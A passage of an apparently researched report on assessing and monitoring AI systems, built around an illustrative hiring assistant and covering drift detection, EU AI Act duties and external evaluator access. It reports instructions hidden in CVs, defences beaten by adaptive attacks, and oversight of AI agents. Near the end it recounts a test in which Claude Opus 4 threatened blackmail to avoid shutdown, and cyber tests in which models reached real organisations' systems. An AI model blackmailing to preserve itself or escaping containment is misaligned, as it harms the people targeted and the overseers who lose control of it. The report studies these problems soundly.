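| When | Before the processing | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 for hiring tools | Before the processing, or by the end of 2027 if it began before 2026 |
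| Who sees it | The authority, if it asks or a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results | The state privacy agency, which receives a summary and can demand the full report |

In California, an executive must also attest to the summary under penalty of perjury, and the first summaries are due in April 2028. These summaries give the agency an overview that European authorities lack, since those authorities usually learn of a DPIA only if they ask for it or the controller reports a high risk. None of the three laws generally gives applicants the full document, although public authorities in the EU must publish a database summary of their assessment for most high-risk systems.

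### What regulators and courts have found

Organisations seldom publish their DPIAs, so it is hard to know how good they usually are. The known cases come mostly from complaints and investigations, which makes them a poor guide to the average. In two of these cases, the organisation had written a DPIA but had not properly examined the harm to the people concerned. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's DPIA for live facial recognition was deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the technology did not infringe the right to privacy. In 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the Home Office had not sufficiently assessed how intrusive it was to track migrants by GPS.

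The ICO also provisionally found in 2023 that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of its chatbot My AI, particularly to children. It accepted a revised DPIA in May 2024, more than a year after the chatbot's launch, when millions of people had already used it.

The ICO's audit of companies that provide AI recruitment tools, published in November 2024, led to almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and some inferred gender or ethnicity from names. Others collected much more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. An employer could have discovered most of this by asking what data the tool used, why, and how long it kept the data. Employers have to answer these questions in a DPIA before they receive any CVs. The ICO advises them to complete it at the procurement stage, when they can still choose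 another product.

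## Keeping the assessment valid after release

The recruitment assistant's risk management file and DPIA describe version 3.2 as it was when the software company tested it. Such evidence can go out of date when the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use change, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. For example, an employer might start hiring warehouse staff, the language model's developer might release an update, or the employer might connect the assistant to a program that rejects everyone who scores below 60.

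Attackers also learn new methods after release. In the illustrative risk entry, the risk from planted instructions became unacceptable if they appeared in more than 0.6% of applications. One popular video about hiding text in CVs could push the share past that limit, even if the software stayed the same.

The company has the least control over the licensed model. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to review 43 requirements for robustness audits and added only one in response, on external components and suppliers.

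### How often deployed models change

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the output. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so they counted only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

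At that rate, a product that relied on one endpoint would have about a 58% chance of facing at least one change within a year, if changes occurred independently. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

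Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts such a model can still compress it or change the software that runs it. To get the full stability of an open-weight model, the software company would have to run a fixed copy itself.

A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two studies used different endpoints and detection rules, so they don't establish that changes have become more frequent. According to Together AI's changelog, one of the eight changes occurred because the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026.

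Both studies detected differences in outputs, which do not necessarily mean lower quality. The 2026 paper also describes a case in which quality fell. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### What a customer can learn about an update

A customer can detect many changes cheaply. The 2026 method uses prompts for which two words are almost tied as the most likely first word of the response, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method needs only the model's ordinary output, while the 2025 method needs probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these.

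Neither method identifies the cause of an alarm, which could be a new model, a new system prompt or new server software. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about suspected changes in the summer of 2025. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. A provider could also evade the check by recognising the test prompts, and a change that only shortened long answers might not affect the first word.

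The employer knows even less, because it sees only the assistant's scores. It could keep 100 invented applications and have the assistant score them every month. This would reveal a change in scoring, but not whether the change came from the parser, the prompt or the model.

A contract can supply some of the missing information. Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. This applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. The article doesn't mention notice of updates, but the software company can hardly keep its documentation current without it. The company should ask for a guaranteed period on a fixed version and access to each new version before the switch.

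### Logs and a measure of drift

For each application, the assistant should log the score, the job type, the language, any recruiter's override, and the versions of the model, parser and prompt. The AI Act generally requires employers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, while the illustrative DPIA commits the company to deleting CVs after 30 days. The company can meet both requirements by storing CV text separately from the logs.

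One simple measure of drift is the total variation distance, which the 2026 study also used. If $p_i$ is the share of applications in score band $i$ during a reference month and $q_i$ is the share now, the distance is

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the assistant's scores look like this (all figures for the assistant are again illustrative):

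| Score | Reference month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 20% | 26% |
| 40–59 | 35% | 39% |
| 60–79 | 30% | 25% |
| 80–100 | 15% | 10% |

The distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.06+0.04+0.05+0.05)=0.10$, so a tenth of the applications would have to move to another band to restore the reference distribution. With 1,000 applications in each month, chance alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.03, so 0.10 is worth investigating. The same distance would not be evidence of a change if each month had only 100 applications, because chance alone would then typically produce about 0.10.

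To check whether chance could explain the shift, the company can pool the data from the two months, split it at random thousands of times and measure the distance each time. If very few of the splits give a distance of 0.10 or more, the shift is probably real. Chauvin and colleagues used the same kind of permutation test in 2025, with a different distance measure.

A real shift in scores can come from the applicants or from the assistant. To tell which, the company can score the same 500 invented CVs every week. If live scores fall while the scores of these CVs stay the same, the applicants or vacancies have probably changed. If the invented CVs' scores move too, something in the assistant has changed.

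Neither check measures accuracy on current applications. If the assistant started to confuse strong and weak warehouse applicants, it could still give the usual number of high and low scores, and the distance would stay near zero.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To measure accuracy directly, the company would need to know who would have done the job well. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, interviews 100 people and hires 10. It may take a year to learn how those 10 perform, and the employer will never learn how the 900 people it didn't interview would have performed. If the assistant began to reject good applicants who trained abroad, the people it did select might perform as well as ever, and the hiring records would contain no sign of a problem.

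The best substitute is probably to have experts judge a monthly random sample of all applications, including low-ranked ones, without seeing the scores. With 200 applications and 94% agreement, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, so a single month's sample can't reliably detect a fall to 92%. Combining a year of samples would reduce the margin to about one point, but by then the fault could have affected a year of applicants.

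A fault like the one at Anthropic could easily go undetected in the monthly sample. Suppose it affects 16% of requests and lowers agreement on those from 94% to 74%. Overall agreement then falls by 3.2 points to 90.8%, which at 50,000 applications a year means about 90 more wrong decisions in three weeks. The fixed CVs would probably reveal the fault sooner, because it would affect about 80 of the 500 and the company knows what each normally scores.

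### Triggers for a new test

The company should decide in advance which results require action, for example:

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between monthly score distributions | Above 0.06, with at least 1,000 applications in each month | An analyst reads 100 recent applications |
| Fixed CVs | More than 5% of pairs change order | The company repeats its tests before any further update |
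| Planted instructions | Above 0.6% of sampled applications | The company revises the risk entry and strengthens the control |
| Expert sample | Entire confidence interval below 90% | The company restores the previous version |
| Another applicant's details in an output | One confirmed case | The company switches the assistant off until it finds the cause |
| New tool, language or use | Any | The company tests it before launch |

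A named person should review these results every week and have the authority to stop an update without the product team's consent. Frequent false alarms would make that job impractical, and six weekly checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about 16 a year. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, which avoids most false alarms but misses smaller changes.

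The company also needs to compare each new version with the original release. If it accepted a one-point fall in agreement at each of six updates, agreement would drop from 94% to 88%, even though no single fall looked serious.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The company could therefore describe in its documentation how it will test and replace the language model. It is unclear how much change such a plan can cover. A document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange information, lists Commission guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation.

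### Fallback and recovery

Monitoring only detects a failure. To be resilient, the assistant also needs a way to recover, and the company has several options.

**Redundancy** means having a second component ready. A backup language model from another developer would keep the assistant running during an outage, but Roy and colleagues' results suggest that its scores might not be comparable with the original model's. If the backup takes over after some applicants for a job have been scored, the assistant should rescore them with the backup model.

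**Fail-safe behaviour** means that a fault leads to the least harmful result. The assistant already sets unreadable files aside, and it could do the same when the model returns no score or a score outside 0 to 100.

Falling back to a person works only if that person has time. If an employer receives 100 applications per working day and each takes four minutes to read, someone needs almost seven hours of reading time for each day the assistant is down. A simpler program could help if it is accurate, but an unranked list would be a better fallback than a ranking from one of the inaccurate keyword-matching programs in Chen and Xiao's tests.

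**Rollback** restores the previous version. The company can keep its old parser and prompts, but it can't restore a model the developer has withdrawn. After a redirect like Together AI's, the old model might be available only from another host. Rollback doesn't change past decisions, so the company also needs to find the affected applications using the version numbers in its logs, rescore them and tell employers whose shortlists would have been different.

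### Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

If the company retrained the assistant every month on recruiters' decisions, the mistake about career breaks described earlier could grow quickly. Suppose people with career breaks should make up 20% of the shortlist, and each round of retraining removes a tenth of their remaining places. Their share would fall to 5.6% after a year. The assistant could still agree almost perfectly with recruiters, because they mostly choose from the top of its list.

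To break the loop, the company needs training examples that the assistant did not influence. Recruiters could judge a random sample of applications without seeing the ranking, and the company could give those judgements extra weight in training. It should also keep the original version running on the same applications for comparison. If the two versions produce different rankings, the company can check which one the experts agree with before releasing the retrained one. The simplest protection is to stop automatic retraining, and for a hiring tool the benefit of monthly learning probably doesn't justify the risk.

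### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Providers must base this monitoring on a plan included in the system's technical documentation.

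The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The July amendments instead require it to adopt guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties for hiring tools begin. That leaves little time to change what a product logs, so the company should design its records before the guidance is published.

The start date for Article 72 and the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 is less clear. The amendments postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that both have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The same reasoning would cover hiring tools. However, the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk don't apply until December 2027,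 and until then a provider has no applicable requirements to check compliance against. A provider already selling such a tool would be safer reporting serious incidents now.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). For the recruitment assistant, the most likely serious incident is discrimination.

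The European Commission consulted on draft guidance on serious incidents until 7 November 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. These become reportable only if they lead to one of the listed harms. A drop in agreement from 94% to 90% might not be reportable if it affected everyone equally, but could be if it mainly affected one ethnic group. Applicants seldom know why they were rejected, so the company may have to find such a case through its own monitoring.

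Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Final deadlines run from the day it learns of the incident. Developers of the most capable models have similar deadlines in the European Commission's Code of Practice:

| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
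| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

If a hiring assistant discriminated against applicants in several countries, that might count as a widespread infringement, and the provider would have only two days to report it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, but a provider that built both the model and the hiring assistant would generally report to the AI Office.

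The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This could conflict with a quick rollback. The company should preserve the faulty version, its settings and its logs before it restores the old one, and inform the authority as early as possible.

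The Code goes further on reassessment, requiring a developer to update its Model Report if, for example, further training or new tools materially change what the model can do, or a serious incident or near miss involves a similar model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before release. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. These rules concern systemic risks, so an update that made CV rankings less stable would probably not trigger a new assessment.

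American state rules have a similar focus. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law would require a report about an update that made the recruitment assistant reject qualified applicants.

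## Where testing practice falls short of the requirements

Real developers seem to test a good deal less thoroughly than the software company in the example. The size of the gap is unclear because most surveys count what companies publish, and a company that publishes nothing about robustness may have tested thoroughly or not at all. If 45 of 100 developers report a robustness test (an illustrative figure), the number that ran one could be anything from 45 to 100. The remedy depends on whether a company skipped the test or just didn't publish it, since it can publish an existing report right away but may need months to run a missing test.

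### Conditions that tests leave out

In the analysis of AI medical devices mentioned earlier, most of the recalled devices from public companies had never undergone clinical testing. Tobey and colleagues add that many of the recalls came within a year of clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration, and that clearance doesn't necessarily require evidence of better outcomes for patients. So these companies may have met the legal requirement without testing their devices in the conditions that mattered. The analysis doesn't prove that the missing trials caused the recalls. To show that, researchers would also need to know how many of the devices still on the market were never clinically tested.

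Evidence from inside companies is rarer. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 answers to internal compliance questionnaires about nine AI systems. Two experts, one in EU AI Act compliance and one in AI engineering, found 37 gaps of 15 kinds, and seven of the nine systems had gaps in more than one area. The study's classification of gaps includes testing only under laboratory conditions and no monitoring after release.

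These answers describe a company's actual practice, so a gap in them probably means that a test or control is missing, not just unpublished. But the sample is weak evidence of how common such gaps are. The researchers, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, assembled it to evaluate a program that detects gaps, and may have favoured systems with many gaps.

### Attacks that are too weak or too short

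Most of the 12 language-model defences that failed against adaptive attacks had done well in their developers' own published tests. The attacks in those tests were too weak, and no survey of published documents would have revealed that.

Outside testers also often get far less than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a team of ten would work only about 400 hours in a week, less than a quarter of the time red-teamers spent on Anthropic's newest classifier safeguards.

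Anthropic's own staff presumably had more time, so the short deadline mainly limits what outsiders can confirm. Ordinary products can go entirely untested against attacks. Driouich and colleagues put such systems in a separate category, which includes language-model products without any check for prompt injection.

Stronger tests also need better containment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic isolated some cybersecurity tests so poorly that their models got into the systems of real organisations, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

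### Pass marks without a date

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to define its metrics and thresholds before it tests. *ComplianceAtlas* counts it as a gap if a company measures accuracy without an absolute pass mark, answers only that the system is "better than baseline", or sets a threshold that covers the model but not the whole product. If the recruitment assistant put 71% of test pairs in the right order, up from 70% in the old version (illustrative figures), it would beat the baseline but still be a poor product.

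Even an absolute figure doesn't show when the company chose it. A provider could run a good test, publish the result and still breach Article 9 by setting the limit after seeing the results. A company could prove very cheaply that it set the limit first by depositing a dated test plan with an outside party, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. This would work even while the robustness standard is missing and experts disagree about who should set the thresholds.

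### What published documents contain

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

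This is decent evidence against the complaint that the Code asks for things nobody does, but weak evidence that companies do them. A passage can touch on a measure without satisfying it, and many of the documents state intentions. Five companies out of more than a dozen is also a minority, so most may have said nothing. Stelling and colleagues say they are not judging legal compliance, and the final Code differs from the draft.

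*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks criterion by criterion and gives the supporting quotation for each grade or notes that there was none. One company earned 75% for sharing evaluation results because it had promised to publish information about its models' capabilities, the relevant evaluations and a risk classification. The grade reflects only that promise, so a reader would have to compare the framework with what the company published about each model to find out whether the company kept it.

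Large AI developers seem to have become less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of these developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford (2025), the 13 companies' scores clustered around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest.

Two changes to the index may have exaggerated the fall. It covered some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the criteria had changed. The new criteria might explain part of the drop in Meta's own score from 60 to 31, but the addition of new companies can't. The index also covers subjects such as training data and economic impact, so a company could lose many points without testing its model any less.

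*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked which categories of information appeared in 100 model cards, the documents that accompany individual models. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, but safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. The review checked only whether a topic appeared, so a single sentence on robustness could count the same as a 30-page evaluation.

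The leading developers publish much more than that. According to the same review, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes red teaming by several outside organisations, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 includes reports on cybersecurity exercises and investigations of the model's internals. A company that builds a hiring tool on a small, little-known model is much more likely to find that the model has no safety documentation.

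One remedy would be for developers to state what they have not tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card on which the developer ticks a box if, for example, it has not systematically tested the model's safety behaviour across languages. The card also has fields for evaluation time and resource limits. It covers only one release, and anyone who fine-tunes the model has to update or replace it. A developer could fill in the card carelessly, but false statements are easier to challenge than missing information.

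### Hiring and credit

Little information about the testing of hiring tools is public, even where the law requires publication. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

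The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The duty covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have an audit that it hasn't posted. The law was supposed to show applicants how hiring tools perform, but nobody can tell from the posted audits even how many employers tested their tools. The audits also concern bias, so a tool could pass one and still change its ranking whenever a CV has two columns.

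Regulators who look inside companies learn more, as the British audit of recruitment tools showed, but that audit was mainly about data protection. In credit scoring, American bank supervisors told banks in 2011 guidance to have models validated by people independent of the developers. Credit models may therefore be better tested than hiring tools, but banks generally keep the validation reports confidential, so outsiders have no good way to know.

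### What an outsider can conclude

Apart from Illinois's audit requirement, the laws described earlier mostly let companies check themselves. When outsiders check a system, their conclusions depend on what they can see. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and the time available separately, because having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains open |
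|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read outputs | The system fails on certain inputs, or failed on none of those tried | Whether a better attack exists, and whether a filter hides a weakness in the model |
| Model internals | Read probabilities and internal signals, calculate attacks, retrain the model | How close the model comes to failing, and whether it lacks an ability or only refuses to use it | Whether the company sells the version that the evaluator examined |
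| Documents and staff | Read code, test records and incident reports, and question engineers | Whether the company set its limits first, left out bad results or knew of a weakness | Whether the records are complete and the answers candid |

Query access is enough to prove that a fault exists, but it is poor at measuring rare faults. For example, if a planted instruction makes a model answer "yes" instead of "no" once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes", and the company's rate limits may not allow that many. An evaluator who can read the model's output probabilities could see the 0.1% in one query.

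Evaluators who also have access to the model's internal signals can attack it more effectively than with queries alone. They can also retrain it to find out whether a refusal conceals a dangerous ability. But they would need the developer's records, or an engineer who remembers the testing, to learn, for example, that the developer ran a test five times and reported the best result.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. The lowest allows queries and provides minimal information, the middle adds limited access to internals and substantial information, and the highest gives full access and comprehensive information. They believe the levels correspond to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. That reading is reasonable, but the Code requires only "appropriate" access and doesn't define the term. A developer could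 call a week of queries appropriate, and an evaluator would have no agreed definition to cite in objecting.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found the same problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. There is no agreed definition of minimum third-party access, and practice varies widely. Research they cite found that some large companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. The British government also wrote in September 2025 that evaluators struggle to get the information they need.

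Hurel and colleagues propose a table that rates each kind of access against seven security risks, from theft of the model to accounts that stay open after the evaluation ends. The ratings are expert judgements. The researchers had Google's support and take developers' worries seriously, but they also conclude that deeper access allows more rigorous evaluation. Their work covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators.

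### A list of requirements for robustness audits

Besides access, auditors need to know what to examine. Owotogbe and colleagues found no earlier study compiling requirements specific to robustness audits, so they searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. Their requirements include, for example, that auditors should state which parts of the system and which failures they leave out, and retest a fault after it is repaired. If the money runs out, auditors should limit their conclusion to what they tested.

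They then invited 1,720 people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the list, and got 128 usable responses. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement, and no requirement fell below 71%. Documenting risks, evidence and conclusions was among the most popular, at 86.7%. Independent review got 75.8%, tied for third from last. Only 3.9% opposed it, but a fifth were neutral.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks from the percentages, because people readily endorse sensible audit requirements when they don't have to pay for them. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year of experience in assessing robustness, another 41% had one to three years, and only a third had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment. More than half were under 25. The literature search may also have missed technical work, because it looked for papers that mentioned interviews or surveys.

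The 44th requirement came from two respondents' comments after the survey, so nobody rated it. It requires auditors to list the outside models, data and services on which a system depends, and to explain how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion. For the recruitment assistant, which runs on another company's model, this may be the most important requirement.

The bigger limit is that Owotogbe and colleagues have not tried the requirements in a real audit. An auditor who followed all 44 might find faults that others miss, or spend most of the budget on paperwork. A trial in which two teams audited the same product, one with the list and one without, would provide initial evidence of whether the requirements help.

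### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Such evaluators could see test records and talk to engineers, which would put them in the last row of the table above.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot review that ran from 21 July to 11 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which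 OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to disclose independently what it had removed.

In three weeks, two people found faults that the company's own staff had apparently missed, which is a strong argument for this kind of access. There is also a strong case for improving the terms of publication.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

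- **Apollo Research** will have six people at the company for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
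- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms on publication are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only from conversations with employees, though it may say if OpenAI refused.

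OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi calls the partners credible but concludes that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak to only some of the staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see a retreat from the pledge. They have a dispute with the company, but they also knew well how it works with outsiders. Judging by the published terms, they seem right, unless OpenAI widens the access in a second phase.

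Anthropic has gone further on access by giving METR employee-level access for a team of six researchers, as Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reported in October. But its choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raises a problem of independence. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

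All these projects concern how advanced models behave and how their developers control them. They might uncover a danger that no customer could find, but they won't show whether the software company's assistant reads a two-column CV correctly.

### The developers' replies

Developers give several reasons for testing less openly than critics want, and the most serious is security. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or examine its filters learns things that would help an attacker. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. According to The Straits Times, companies also fear that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

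These risks justify controls on access, and such controls already exist. In the summer pilot, the evaluators used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. Other industries use temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Security is also a good reason to withhold a working attack, but it hardly ever requires a company to withhold the number of attempts, the success rate or the date it set its limit.

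Cost is a better reason for small companies to limit testing than for large ones. External evaluations take staff away from other work, and some respondents in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against overburdening low-risk systems. A full audit with all 44 requirements would be excessive for a tool that sorts an office's incoming mail. But paying two experts for 40 hours each, as in the misuse test described earlier, is a modest expense for a company that ranks 50,000 applicants a year and a trivial one for a developer with billions in revenue.

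Test results are worth publishing even though, as some object, methods change so quickly that any published test will soon be out of date. If a result gives the date, the version and the kind of attack, it can mislead only a reader who ignores those details. The speed of change is a good reason not to write one fixed attack into a law.

It is quite plausible that companies have also run tests they don't publish, especially because the Code doesn't require developers to publish their full Model Reports. The transparency surveys can't rule this out. But a company that claims to have run unpublished tests can show the report in confidence to an independent expert or to the AI Office, which has started to request such information. If it won't show the report to anyone, outsiders have no reason to credit it with the tests. Buyers would still need at least a summary, because confidential proof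 doesn't help an employer choose between two hiring tools.

### What money can fix and what needs new science

Many of these gaps can be closed with existing methods. A company's current staff can record when it set its pass marks, list the languages it didn't test and explain how it counted successes. Driouich and colleagues class updates to documents, policies and settings as low effort, and new test suites as medium. Longer evaluations, trials in real hospitals and a few hundred German CVs cost more, but researchers know how to organise them. Independent checks of hiring tools would mainly need trained people, and somebody other than the provider to choose and pay them.

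Researchers have developed methods that let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, which could make access to the most sensitive models safer. Charnock and colleagues expect that these methods must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. The remaining work is mostly engineering, and companies could speed it up by funding it.

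Spending more on the current tests would not clarify what some of them measure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote in December 2025, as Tobey and colleagues quote it, that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. The company can compare the recruitment assistant's scores with expert judgement, but no panel of experts has the right answers for a quality such as a model's willingness to deceive its developers.

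Tests for such behaviour have drawn the sharpest criticism. The UK AI Security Institute argued in a July 2025 report that many of them rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In a well-known example, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional employee's e-mails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail. The researchers had set out to produce this result and blocked the model's other options one at a time. They defend the method by saying it shows what a model might do in the worst circumstances.

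Researchers could address part of this criticism by adding a control group, an established method that is easy to use in a test that runs on a computer. In the blackmail test, for instance, they could give the model the same e-mails without the plan to shut it down and count the threats again. It is harder to learn how often a model that behaves badly in an invented office would do so in a real one. Nobody can yet calculate that from the test result, or say how many attempts without a failure would be enough to rule out such behavior.
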